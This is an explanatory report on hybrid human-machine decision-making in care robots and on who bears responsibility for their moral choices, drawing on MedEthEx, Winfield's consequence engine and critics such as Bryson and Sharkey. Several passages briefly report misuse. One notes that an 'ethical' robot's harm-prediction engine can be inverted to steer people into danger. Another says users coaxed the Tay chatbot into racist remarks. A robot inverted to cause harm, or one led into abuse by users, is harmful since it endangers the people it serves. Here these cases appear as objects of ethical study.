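# Hybrid human-machine cognition in robots, and who is responsible for their moral choices

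## Three ways to divide a moral decision between people and robots

A robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and exerts force on them. Much of what robots do requires no moral decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a typical industrial robot follows a completely defined script, with minimal sensory input and no learning or reasoning, and industry was installing around 500,000 new ones a year in 2019. Moral questions arise when robots work among people they can help or hurt, such as patients, passengers, or old people who need care. Something then has to determine what the robot does when good aims conflict, and if the result is bad, people will want to know whom to blame.

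The robot can make the decision itself. A person can make it, with a machine improving what that person can perceive, recall or work out. Or a machine can make it, drawing on human judgement for the parts it cannot handle. When human and machine processing together produce one decision, this is called *hybrid cognition*. The choice between these designs affects safety, and it also affects responsibility because each design puts a different person, or no person, close to the harm.

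### The care-home case

A robot in a care home brings a resident his evening medicine, and he refuses it. Nobody calls a doctor, and during the night he suffers serious harm that a doctor would probably have prevented.

Suppose first that the robot decided. Its program represents the resident's wish to be left alone and the risk of a missed dose, weights each, and favors the wish. The robot logs the refusal and goes on to the next room. This is an *ethical robot*, one built to represent moral considerations and choose its own actions by them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes the ideal as a robot that can evaluate the consequences of its actions and morally justify its choices. Leaving the man alone was defensible. *The promise of ethical machines*, an opinion piece in Inquirer, holds that a robot looking after one elderly person would have to respect that person's autonomy,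 so a robot that kept insisting would also be at fault.

Now suppose the robot only delivers and reports. This is a *simple robot*, one that carries out tasks but makes no moral decisions. A nurse receives its report of the refusal, together with a machine's estimate of the danger, say a 2 per cent chance of serious harm before morning. She considers both alongside what she knows of the man and decides that the matter can wait. This arrangement is called *machine-augmented human cognition*.

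In the last version, called *human-assisted machine cognition*, the robot again makes the decision, but it sends cases it cannot classify to a worker in another city. Here it cannot tell whether the man's refusal is a considered wish or a sign of confusion. The worker watches a short clip and answers that the man seems clear-headed. The robot adds that answer to its calculation and does not call a doctor.

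The care-home case is invented, but researchers have studied similar ones. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked ordinary adults and ethics experts what a robot should do while sorting pills with an older adult and while playing a game with a child. When the person was performing badly, ordinary adults were wary of letting the robot deceive the older adult, for whom the stakes were high, and most of the ethical theories in the survey also gave reasons for caution. So secretly putting the medicine in the man's tea probably wouldn't easily resolve the care-home case.

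### Telling the arrangements apart

To tell the three arrangements apart, it helps to ask who has the final say when the person and the machine disagree, and whose reasons explain what happened. Listing the parts is not enough, because all three include a robot and a program, and two also include a person.

| Arrangement | If person and machine disagree | Why nobody called a doctor |
|---|---|---|
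| Ethical robot | No person takes part at the time, so the robot's choice stands | The program gave more weight to the wish than to the risk |
| Machine-augmented human cognition | The nurse's choice stands | The nurse judged the risk small enough to wait |
| Human-assisted machine cognition | The robot's choice stands, even if the worker would have called a doctor | The program's weights, plus the worker's answer on one point |

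Even if designers make the remote worker's answer final, as some would, the worker has much less authority than that suggests, because the robot's program determines which cases it refers to the worker. If the program had classified the refusal as an ordinary one, the worker would never have heard of the man.

The nurse's moral role can similarly pass to the machine. Corti, a real system like the one she uses, advises a human on the risk that a caller is having a heart attack and leaves the final decision to the human. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who criticize efforts to build moral machines, argued in 2018 that anyone who supports those efforts should also accept that the human's moral role in such a case will inevitably pass to the machine. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who defend those efforts, rejected that inference in their part of *Responses to a Critique of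 Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). Whether or not the shift is inevitable, it can happen without any change to the software if the nurse always accepts the system's estimate.

Her arrangement is still formally machine-augmented human cognition, since she could overrule the machine whenever she liked. But if she would have accepted any number on the screen, then the number, rather than her own reasons, explains why nobody called a doctor. In The Christian Science Monitor's *In a future full of robots, where do humans fit in?*, Heather Roff, a researcher who has worked on autonomous weapons, described a person who does this job in name only as "some patsy sitting in a cubicle somewhere pushing a button". Roff says the human must have a pretty good idea of what he is asking the system to do.

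A record of constant agreement does not prove that a nurse is merely approving the machine's decisions. She may check every estimate against the chart and find, month after month, that the estimates are sound. Her record would look the same as that of a colleague who never checks. The two nurses would respond differently to a bad estimate, so a care home could tell them apart by including a few obviously wrong ones in a training exercise. A nurse who catches them is making the decision herself, while for one who doesn't, the machine is deciding and she is only signing off.

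The test also assumes that an observer can tell the person's contribution from the machine's. This is easy when a nurse reads a number on a screen, but it becomes harder as the person and machine are more closely connected. *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, by Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, illustrates this with two extremes: a person who uses a chatbot to help write an abstract, and a brain-computer interface with feedback loops between a human brain and a language model. In the second system, the question "whose reasons?" may have no clear answer. Care robots are far from that extreme, and the test works for them.

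### Where the distinction comes from

The division into these three arrangements has no known single author. The closest wording is in a trade article, BigDATAwire's *Unleashing Artificial Intelligence with Human-Assisted Machine Learning* (2016), which uses both "machine-augmented human cognition" and "human-assisted machine cognition". But the article is about companies that pay people to supply training data for machine learning. It presents the two phrases as two ways of looking at the fact that artificial intelligence needs people, and it does not discuss robots or blame.

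Philosophers and computer scientists have already described parts of this three-way division. The closest match is Lyreskog and colleagues' contrast between human-assisted AI and AI-assisted human decision-making, which they draw in order to ask about responsibility. Their example of human-assisted AI, however, is people who help to train an algorithm, whereas the remote worker helps with a decision already under way. They also leave out the robot that decides alone. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, include it, asking whether a robot could be responsible and then, separately, whether a group of humans and robots could be. According to Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?*, Amanda Sharkey sees a choice between improving robots until people can safely trust them with moral decisions and keeping robots away from such decisions, and she prefers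 the second. Ron Chrisley, in the abstract of a talk for Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Ron Chrisley* (2020), looks for a middle path between systems that merely turn inputs into outputs and robots that reason about their own obligations.

Researchers also define hybrid intelligence differently. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet, de Rijke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments human abilities instead of replacing them. The nurse fits this definition well, but the remote worker fits it badly because the robot has taken over most of a job that a person in the room used to do. Lyreskog and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any combination of the two that serves some goal, and this report uses "hybrid cognition" in a sense closer to theirs.

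### What a robot's body adds

A care home could run the same program on a tablet by the bed. The screen would show a reminder, the man would press "no", and the program would decide whether to alert anyone. The harm in the care-home case came from a call that nobody made, not from a collision or a crushed hand, and software on a tablet could also fail to make that call. This raises the question of what difference the robot makes.

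Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, gives the fullest answer. Software without a body harms people mainly through information and institutions, for example by ranking them unfairly, leaking their private information or keeping them from a service. A robot can do all of that, and it can also collide with people, restrain them, touch them or block their way, even when its program is quite crude. Because a failure can cause immediate physical harm, engineers have to show that the machine stops safely and that a human override is "practically possible, not merely nominal". For example, an override is only nominal if a robot arm finishes moving before a nurse two floors away can reach the button.

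A robot's physical presence also affects consent. A machine that stands at a man's bedside holding out a cup is harder to ignore than a tablet, and Küçükuncular argues that closeness and touch make consent more ambiguous and refusal more difficult in practice. A rule that would feel like red tape in software can feel like pressure from another person when a robot acts it out. This matters in the care-home case because every version treats the man's "no" as evidence of what he wants. A "yes" given with the robot standing over him would have been weaker evidence than a "yes" on a screen.

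A delivery robot can also replace the person who carries in the medicine, whereas a reminder on a tablet does not. This may be the most important difference here, though it is the least technical, because that person might have noticed that the man looked grey and called a doctor without being asked to decide anything.

But having a body doesn't make a robot a moral decision-maker. A robot that halts when someone walks in front of it is following a built-in precaution, without deliberating. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* explains the philosopher James Moor's classification, in which such a machine is an implicit ethical agent. The simple robot in the nurse's version could well be one.

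### Kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible for what happened to the resident?" is several questions, and disputes about robots often go wrong because two people are answering different ones.

One kind of responsibility, *causal responsibility*, carries no blame. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) uses the example of the sun, which we call responsible for melting a candle although it can't answer for anything. In this sense, the robot shares responsibility for the harm with the people who programmed it, the man who refused, and the nurse or remote worker in the versions that have one.

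*Moral responsibility* means being the proper target of praise or blame for an outcome. A machine can do a bad thing without being morally responsible for it. The Conscious Entities post compares robots with chess computers, which don't know they are playing chess and have no wish to win, although it would be pedantic to deny that they play. On this view, the robot's failure to call a doctor can be a bad act even though the robot is not a bad agent. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* requires a responsible agent to have judgement, the ability to communicate, and autonomy, which includes knowledge of consequences and some scope of influence. People have these abilities to different extents, so the paper treats responsibility as a matter of degree. A nurse and a remote worker might both be responsible, but to different degrees.

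*Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome and answer for it to others. The paper breaks responsibility into five elements: who is responsible, for what, before which authority, towards which affected party, and under which norms. A thief answers for a stolen book before a judge, towards the book's owner, under the criminal code. In the care home, the manager might answer for the missing call before an inspector, towards the resident and his family, under the rules for care homes. She owes the explanation even if she was asleep at the time and did nothing wrong.

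*Liability* is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can exist without blame. Under some product-liability rules, for instance, a robot's manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defect in the robot even if no one at the firm was careless.

The responsibility discussed so far is for harm that has already happened. Responsibility can also be forward-looking, a duty to bring something about or keep it going. In this sense, P is responsible for X to Q if P owes it to Q to see to it that X, as Lyreskog and colleagues define it. The care home owes it to its residents to make sure that somebody who can call a doctor follows up a refused dose, and it had this duty before anything went wrong. Lyreskog and colleagues would give forward-looking responsibility more weight than blame in mixed systems of people and machines, partly because people usually analyse a system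 in order to improve it. That seems right for future residents, but less obviously right for the harmed resident's family, who may want to hear that somebody did wrong as well as that the home has changed its procedures.

### Control and knowledge

Lyreskog and colleagues state the usual conditions for blame: a person is responsible for an outcome if they caused it, knew what it would entail, and could reasonably have acted otherwise. The last two are a *knowledge condition* and a *control condition*. Both come from Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* treats an act as involuntary if force or ignorance caused it.

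Many people would widen the knowledge condition to include what a person should have known, which matters in a care home. The nurse had control, since she had a telephone. Whether she had knowledge depends on the estimate. If the 2 per cent estimate was badly wrong and nothing available to her suggested this, her ignorance is a fair excuse. But if the chart on her desk recorded that the man had collapsed after his last missed dose, she should have looked at it, and her ignorance doesn't excuse her.

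The remote worker had less knowledge and less control. The worker saw a clip of one man for a few seconds, had no chart, and answered a question about confusion, not about doctors. Perhaps nobody had explained what the robot would do with the answer. In this version, the worker also had no way to make the call. Although the worker may well be the only human named in the log, it would be odd to put most of the blame on them.

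With the ethical robot, no human made any decision that evening. The people who set the program's weights had plenty of control months earlier, when they knew about refusals in general but nothing about this resident. If they knew too little to be blamed, and nobody else knew more, the harm falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where blame seems due but no one meets the conditions for it. The Andersons would be less ready to excuse the designers. In their view, an ethical machine makes ethical decisions and acts on them but lacks the qualities that would make it responsible for them. They consider this an advantage because they want the humans who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour.

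## The case for robots that make moral decisions themselves

The Andersons' plan to blame the people who build an ethical robot is useful only if there is a good reason to build one. Defenders of such robots most often argue that robots will end up in situations where someone may be hurt and no person is available to decide.

### When nobody answers

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz gives an example close to the care-home case. A robot looks after a patient who can hardly move, and it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The drug would do no harm, but the wireless connection is down and the robot can't reach the supervisor. It has to either break the rule or leave the patient in pain.

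Scheutz expects trouble of this kind because designers can't foresee everything people will do with and around a robot. Even a sensible precaution can cause harm. He imagines a warehouse robot whose obstacle-avoidance program makes it stop suddenly when a worker comes near. The worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it and gets hurt.

Scheutz argues that robots need to represent norms and values explicitly and reason about them, roughly as people do, because a list of forbidden actions isn't enough. A robot with such a list may stand idle when someone needs help. If engineers also forbid idleness and have the robot choose the best permitted action, there will be situations in which no available action is permitted. The robot could then fall back on the action with the highest utility, the score by which it ranks its options, but nothing guarantees that this score reflects harm to people.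 If carrying a badly wounded person to hospital uses a lot of energy, for example, the robot might just call for help and wait. Scheutz admits that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of, but he doesn't think engineers can wait until psychologists and philosophers agree.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made a similar case in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. They argue, in a passage quoted in *Machine Ethics* by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, that people can trust a multipurpose machine to work away from its owners only if they are confident that it will respect the appropriate norms. This takes more than ordinary product safety, because the machine has to choose its actions in light of the harm they might do, even if it "knows" about harm only metaphorically.

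The worldwide shortage of caregivers is another, more mundane reason to let robots make moral decisions. Adam Poulsen, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, expects it to make robots with some moral ability necessary. Good care depends on the particular patient, so he wants a care robot to adapt its behavior to that patient's values. But he would let it make moral choices only in limited situations that its designers have settled beforehand. He wouldn't let a surgical robot make them at all, because a moral decision during an operation might injure the patient.

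Scheutz thinks the only alternative to morally competent robots is to prohibit autonomous ones, which he considers unrealistic. That conclusion seems hasty. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged place without anyone giving it a moral role, and a second phone line would have solved the painkiller problem without any moral reasoning by the robot. But a phone line doesn't help when a robot must decide within a second. Ben Byford, another contributor to *Responses*, makes this point about self-driving cars, where a passenger who has stopped paying attention can't take over in time. So the argument for morally competent robots is strongest for fast decisions and weaker for slow ones like the refused medicine, where a robot usually has hours to find somebody.

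### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor's classification, which includes the implicit ethical agents mentioned earlier, gives a way to judge how much moral ability a robot needs for this. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with *ethical impact agents*, whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So are the robot jockeys that ride camels in Qatar, because they reduce the need to exploit children as riders.

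*Implicit ethical agents* have precautions built into their design. A cash machine has no representation of honesty or theft, but it checks that the customer has the money, pays out the right amount and often limits how much anyone can withdraw in a day.

*Explicit ethical agents* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor takes his examples from fiction, including Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who cannot kill a human even under orders. He also imagines using such a robot to decide whom to help first after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where he considers the human relief effort to have been dangerously incompetent.

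*Full ethical agents* make ethical judgements too, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity for thoughts and aims that are about something. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor recommends aiming for explicit ethical agents. Full agents may never exist, and he thinks implicit ones are too modest a goal. The ethical robot in the care-home case is an explicit agent. Moor also cautions that a robot may be competent to make a decision that people still have good reason to keep for themselves, a point missing from some of the later literature. For example, a robot might choose a woman's next meal very well, but she might still prefer to choose it herself.

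### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have been building explicit ethical agents since the 2000s. The first program described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) is called Jeremy. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, and how likely it is. Jeremy multiplies the two, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. The researchers gave up on the theory behind Jeremy because it could justify killing one person to save five.

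The Andersons and Armen turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several *prima facie duties*, each of which a person should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross offered only intuition as a way to tell which duty is stronger in a given case, so they wrote a program that learns this from ethicists' verdicts.

Their program, MedEthEx, deals with the care-home problem. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx advises the worker and doesn't control a robot. But in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the Andersons' general approach to both a simulated and a real robot.

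MedEthEx starts from scores on three duties. For avoiding harm, an action scores from −2, if it will probably allow severe harm that the worker could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm. The scale for doing good also runs from −2 to +2 and concerns the patient's quality of life. For respecting autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation, isn't under pressure from others, and isn't acting out of pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear.

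The program then needs examples with verdicts, and it got four:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his religion has long forbidden him to take medicines. Accept.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours about it. Accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. Try again.
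- A patient with a large growth on his face, who is probably depressed, refuses safe surgery that could transform his life. Try again.

For each example the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It then searches for minimum differences that fit all four verdicts and none of their opposites. The resulting rule is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great improvement in quality of life.

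This example applies the rule to the man who refused his evening medicine. For simplicity, the medicine makes no difference to his quality of life beyond preventing harm. The three scores are invented and represent avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order.

| The man's situation | Accept the refusal | Try again | Trying again minus accepting | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
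| He understands the risk, and some harm is likely | −1, 0, +2 | +1, 0, −1 | +2, 0, −3 | Accept |
| He is confused, and some harm is likely | −1, 0, +1 | +1, 0, −1 | +2, 0, −2 | Try again |
| He is confused, but harm is unlikely | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −2 | Accept |

The top two rows differ by a single point for autonomy. A rule with separate conditions can match Anderson and Armen's verdicts in both the chemotherapy and antibiotic cases, but fixed weights for each duty, like those in the care-home program, cannot. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is two points better on both harm and good, while accepting is two points better on autonomy. The verdict is to try again, so a point of harm plus a point of good must outweigh a point of autonomy. In the antibiotic case, trying again is four points better on both harm and good, while accepting is only three points better on autonomy.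 The same weights would therefore require the worker to keep pressing the religious patient, but the verdict is to accept.

The bottom row shows a weakness in the scale. Because the scale covers only what is *likely*, a 2 per cent chance of serious harm before morning would probably score 0, and the robot would leave a confused man alone. Jeremy had a separate number for likelihood, but in their later work the Andersons leave probability to whatever part of the system supplies the scores. Much of the moral decision is therefore made before the rule is applied, when someone or something scores an old man's muddled "no" as +1. In MedEthEx a health worker does this scoring, but a robot on its own would have to do it from its sensor data.

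The actions a program can choose from matter as much as the scores. MedEthEx compares accepting a patient's decision with trying again to change it. Calling a doctor isn't an option, so a robot with this program could have followed the rule perfectly and still never have made the call that the resident needed. The Andersons later used a wider range of actions for a Nao, a small humanoid robot that they were preparing for eldercare. These included reminding a patient about medicine, warning a patient who doesn't comply and notifying an overseer.

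### How well the learned rules do

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a general version of the method, which can start without any list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and gives a verdict. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to explain it by naming another feature or a finer difference of degree. Having to do this is useful for the ethicist even outside robotics.

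To test the rules, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists and compared their answers with the program's. The questions covered reminders to take medicine, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or about 88 per cent, and a majority gave the same answer as the program on every question.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because some 60 per cent of the questions came from the cases on which Anderson and Anderson had trained the program. One of the five was also the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent. Winfield and colleagues also report Thomas Arnold and Scheutz's objection that a test like this assesses only a machine's decisions, not its reasons. That is less of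 a problem for the Andersons' program than for most, since anyone can read its rules and trace each part back to the cases that produced it.

The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the issue in the care-home case. Anderson and Anderson say that people are less likely to leave such an ethically sensitive matter to a machine, and they hold that machines shouldn't decide where ethicists disagree. So two of the best-known defenders of ethical robots would hesitate to let one decide about the resident's medicine.

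*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 designs for ethical machines, points out that not acting is also a moral decision, a fact that some people in the field think this caution overlooks. If the designers of the resident's robot forbid it to judge refusals, it will still do something when he refuses, whether that is calling a nurse every time or moving on to the next room. The designers will have made that moral decision for it. Calling a nurse every time is probably the better default, provided that the home has one to answer.

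### Simulating what happens next

Alan Winfield, a roboticist, worked from an everyday example and used no ethicists' verdicts. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) explains that he started from the thought that someone who sees a stranger about to walk into a hole in the pavement will intervene. To do so, they must predict where the stranger's next steps will lead. Robots can make similar predictions with a simulator, a program engineers normally use to test a robot's software before running it on the real machine. Winfield's group put a simulator inside the robot and called it a consequence engine.

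The engine contains a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot and anyone near it, and a copy of the robot's own control program. It simulates what would happen to the robot and to the person under each of the robot's roughly 30 possible actions. It scores each outcome from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous), with a collision scoring 4, and the robot performs the action with the lowest combined score. The engine repeats this process every half second.

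Suppose a person is walking towards a hole. If the robot stands still, the danger scores are 0 for the robot and 10 for the person, a total of 10. If it moves into the person's path, the scores are 4 each, a total of 8. The robot moves into the person's path because the total is lower, although standing still would be safer for the robot.

Winfield's group tried this with small wheeled robots called e-pucks and later with Nao robots. A zone designated as dangerous stood in for the hole, and other robots played the humans. When one "human" headed for this zone, the ethical robot left its own route and intercepted it in every run.

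Then they added a second "human", also heading for the hole. In many runs the robot wavered between the two, and in one run both fell in even though it could easily have reached one of them. The engine ran every half second and could select the other "human" each time, so the robot kept switching between them while time ran out. Making it stick to its first choice would presumably save one of them, but might also prevent it from responding to a real change in the situation.

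The care-home case shows a different limitation of Winfield's engine. It scores only danger, so it cannot take the resident's wish into account. It would treat a man who refuses his medicine for good reasons the same as a man who hasn't noticed the hole. Moor raises a similar worry about the rule in Isaac Asimov's stories that a robot may not, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. A robot that followed this rule might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans carry some risk. Winfield says the rule he gave his robot matches Asimov's.

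Some critics say a robot like this is only a safer machine, not an ethical one. Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, a philosopher Winfield consulted, thought he could claim slightly more. Nearly every moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, though it may not choose the right action all things considered. In Robohub, Winfield calls it an "ethical zombie" because it can't choose whether to follow its rule and can't justify its actions afterwards.

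### Misuse, and rules in ordinary language

The engine that keeps people out of a hole could also steer them into one. It already predicts which actions will harm somebody, so a programmer would only have to make the robot prefer those actions. Vanderelst and Winfield showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* how easily someone can turn an ethical robot to harmful ends. The Andersons' method could be abused in the same way, since anyone who swapped the ethicists' verdicts for their opposites would get a rule for doing the wrong thing.

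Hospitals keep drugs even though they can be abused, and the risk of abuse alone isn't a reason to reject ethical robots either. But a defender of ethical robots has to show both that the program makes good choices and that the owner can control who changes it. Winfield and colleagues ask for safeguards of this kind before anyone uses such machines outside the laboratory. In 2019 they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues' count of 48 is higher because it includes software and designs that exist only on paper. In July 2025 Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use, and he expected none for some years.

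Engineers have meanwhile moved away from building such rules by hand. Google DeepMind has produced written "constitutions" for robots, and in 2025 it introduced a robot safety benchmark called ASIMOV. A care-home manager can read a written rule such as "do not leave a person in danger" much more easily than a set of score differences, but the written rule leaves more for the robot's software to work out, such as whether a confused man without his evening pill is in danger. The rule alone doesn't show how the software will do that, whereas an inspector could find the number that determined a decision in the Andersons' program.

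### Blaming the people who built it

Winfield and colleagues give some support to the Andersons' view of blame when they answer the complaint that ethical robots are merely safe. They say that the intention behind an act makes it ethical, and that although a robot has no intentions, its designers do. If the designers' good intentions make a rescue ethical, it seems fair to hold their carelessness against them when a rescue fails.

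Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders give machines a larger moral role. In the definition that Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, an agent is morally accountable for anything that it is the source of and that is open to moral assessment. To be morally responsible, it must also have the right intentional states, roughly the right beliefs and aims. The robot was the source of the decision not to call a doctor, and people can judge that decision as good or bad, so on this definition the robot is accountable without being responsible.

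This accountability is more limited than the care-home manager's, because a robot can supply a log but can't answer for what is in it. If a robot is accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense, people can repair or reprogram it, which Moor also suggests for robots that cause harm. That protects the next resident, but it doesn't excuse any of the people involved or identify which of them was at fault.

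The designers couldn't foresee this particular resident, which is a problem for the Andersons. Scheutz's argument depends on designers being unable to foresee such cases. If they could list every situation in advance, they could write down what the robot should do in each one, and it would need no moral competence. So the case for an ethical robot is strongest when its designers can know least about the choices it will make, which is also when it is hardest to blame them for those choices.

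However, a designer who cannot foresee a particular patient can still foresee his kind of case. MedEthEx allows for three levels of possible harm, three of possible benefit and two sorts of refusal, which makes 18 cases. It learned from four of them, and a designer could read through the other 14 in an afternoon. The designer would find that a robot following the learned rule accepts the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and tries again in the other seven. One of the 11 is a confused patient for whom harm is unlikely. Designers who sold a robot with this rule would have approved of leaving such a patient alone, and never having met him would not excuse them.

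Anderson and Anderson's program learned from six cases when a car should take control from its driver. Under the resulting rule, one action is preferable to another if it does better either at keeping the car in its lane or at preventing imminent harm to people, whatever else it does. Suppose a driver swerves into an empty lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back. The rule then ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone because it keeps the car in its lane, but also ranks it below because it endangers the child. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything and that more would refine the rule, so the conflict is a minor problem in a demonstration. But a manufacturer that put the rule on the road couldn't claim that nobody had thought of such a case, because anyone could have found the conflict by reading the rule, which is a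 few lines long. The Andersons present readable rules as one of the main advantages of their approach, though oversights are harder to spot in larger rules.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a robot keeps learning after delivery. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino hold designers and informed owners responsible for rules that the designers wrote, but they think responsibility shifts towards the machine when it has worked out its rules from experience. This shift only helps if a robot can bear blame at all. They also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it, some of whom coaxed it into racist remarks. Microsoft accepted what Alaieri and Vellino call a "meta-responsibility" for not predicting this.

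Designers of a learning care robot could accept blame in the same way, for releasing a machine whose behaviour they knew they couldn't predict. The resident's family could rightly blame them for letting an unpredictable robot into his room, but still couldn't blame anyone for deciding to leave him without a doctor.

It also isn't obvious who counts as a designer. The verdicts behind MedEthEx came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. If a robot harms someone because one of those verdicts was wrong, the ethicist who supplied it seems at least as much to blame as the programmer who entered it. The care home might share the blame if its staff chose the score for a 2 per cent risk.

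Winfield and colleagues propose checks that would make it harder for a firm to claim ignorance. A panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives would examine the robot's rules or its training cases. The robot would log every ethical decision, and people would review all of them during a probationary period, including those that did no harm. A firm that skipped these steps would be blameworthy for what it failed to find out.

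A firm that took all of them might still sell a robot that meets a combination of circumstances no reasonable reviewer would have thought of. The Andersons would then have to accept a responsibility gap, or say that the designers were wrong to let a robot make such decisions at all.

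## The case for simple robots and better-equipped human judgement

Several critics of ethical robots think designers are wrong to let a robot make moral decisions at all. They would keep the care-home robot simple and leave the decision to the nurse. Their reasons differ so much that an answer to one critic often doesn't address the others' objections.

### Bryson on keeping responsibility human

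Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, believes robots should continue to serve people. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, her view assumes that people will own robots and therefore be responsible for the robots' existence and abilities.

For Bryson, a moral agent is something that a society holds responsible for its actions. Societies decide whether robots are moral agents, just as they decide the exact age at which a child becomes responsible. Scientists can't discover either. People also decide which robots to build, so they can avoid building any that would have a claim to moral agency.

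Bryson accepts that engineers can program a robot to recognize which of several actions society approves of and to choose that one. In her terms, the robot then takes a moral action, as a dog does when it obeys a learned rule, though the dog's owner is still responsible for what the dog does.

She poses a trick question, asking whether it would be moral to build a machine that would, of its own volition, choose anything but the most moral action. If a robot does what its makers intended, they are as responsible as if they had used any other tool. People could reasonably say that it acted of its own volition only if its makers had left its workings so obscure that nobody could predict what it would do, which she compares to wilful negligence. She rejects machine learning as an excuse, because developers can test how a trained system responds even when they can't say what each part of it represents,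 and she is stricter on this point than Alaieri and Vellino.

Bryson expects that holding robots responsible would benefit the people behind them. Citizens might blame a robot for needless deaths in a war when a politician was at fault. A company could set up a robot as a separate legal person with hardly any money and transfer the company's liabilities to it. Jailing or bankrupting that robot would deter nobody. She concedes that treating very complex machines as moral agents might one day be the simplest way to control them, but she wouldn't give up human responsibility on the basis of speculation.

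None of this rules out the Andersons' robot. The Andersons also want people to take the blame, and anyone can read their program's rules. A manufacturer that published a short rule about refused medicine and answered for its results would meet most of Bryson's concerns. Her argument is more useful for settling who must answer for a robot than how much the robot should decide.

### Sharkey on moral competence

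The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey would still object if a manufacturer accepted the blame, because she expects the robot to decide badly. She thinks a situation demands moral competence when it is ambiguous, has no single correct answer and requires understanding the people in it. A cash machine doesn't need this competence to pay out the right sum, and neither does Winfield's robot at the hole, which she thinks solves a safety problem. But a robot does need it to decide when to stop a child from doing something, or whether to serve a customer in a bar. The resident's refusal is also this kind of situation.

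As part of her evidence, Sharkey notes that the systems she reviewed worked only in narrow settings chosen by their designers, such as a simulated errand in which a program learned to get medicine without stealing it. She also draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the way mammals care for their young and feel distress when those close to them are in danger. Robots have no living bodies and can't feel pain or care even about themselves, so Sharkey doubts they could develop a moral sense in this way.

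The research record is now the weaker part of her case, because she was writing before today's language models and programs have since become much better at following ordinary speech. Churchland's point doesn't depend on how well machines handle language, but it leaves open whether a program without feelings could still make good choices when someone refuses a dose.

Wallach has suggested that engineers will learn the limits of moral machines by building and testing them. Sharkey replies that developers are more interested in showing what their machines do well, and that we can know an unfeeling robot nanny would harm children without leaving them with one for long periods. Sharkey's argument is convincing for robot nannies, but less so for a robot that only asks a second time whether someone wants a pill.

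She also distinguishes between a robot, which has to use its own sensors to interpret a social situation as it happens, and a medical program, which gets its information from people. This distinction favours the nurse's version of the care-home case, in which the program calculates a risk and a person looks at the man.

### Whether anyone needs an artificial moral agent

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins put the burden of proof on those who want to build *artificial moral agents*, robots that reason morally about a situation without human input at the time. They review the published reasons for building such robots and find none good enough.

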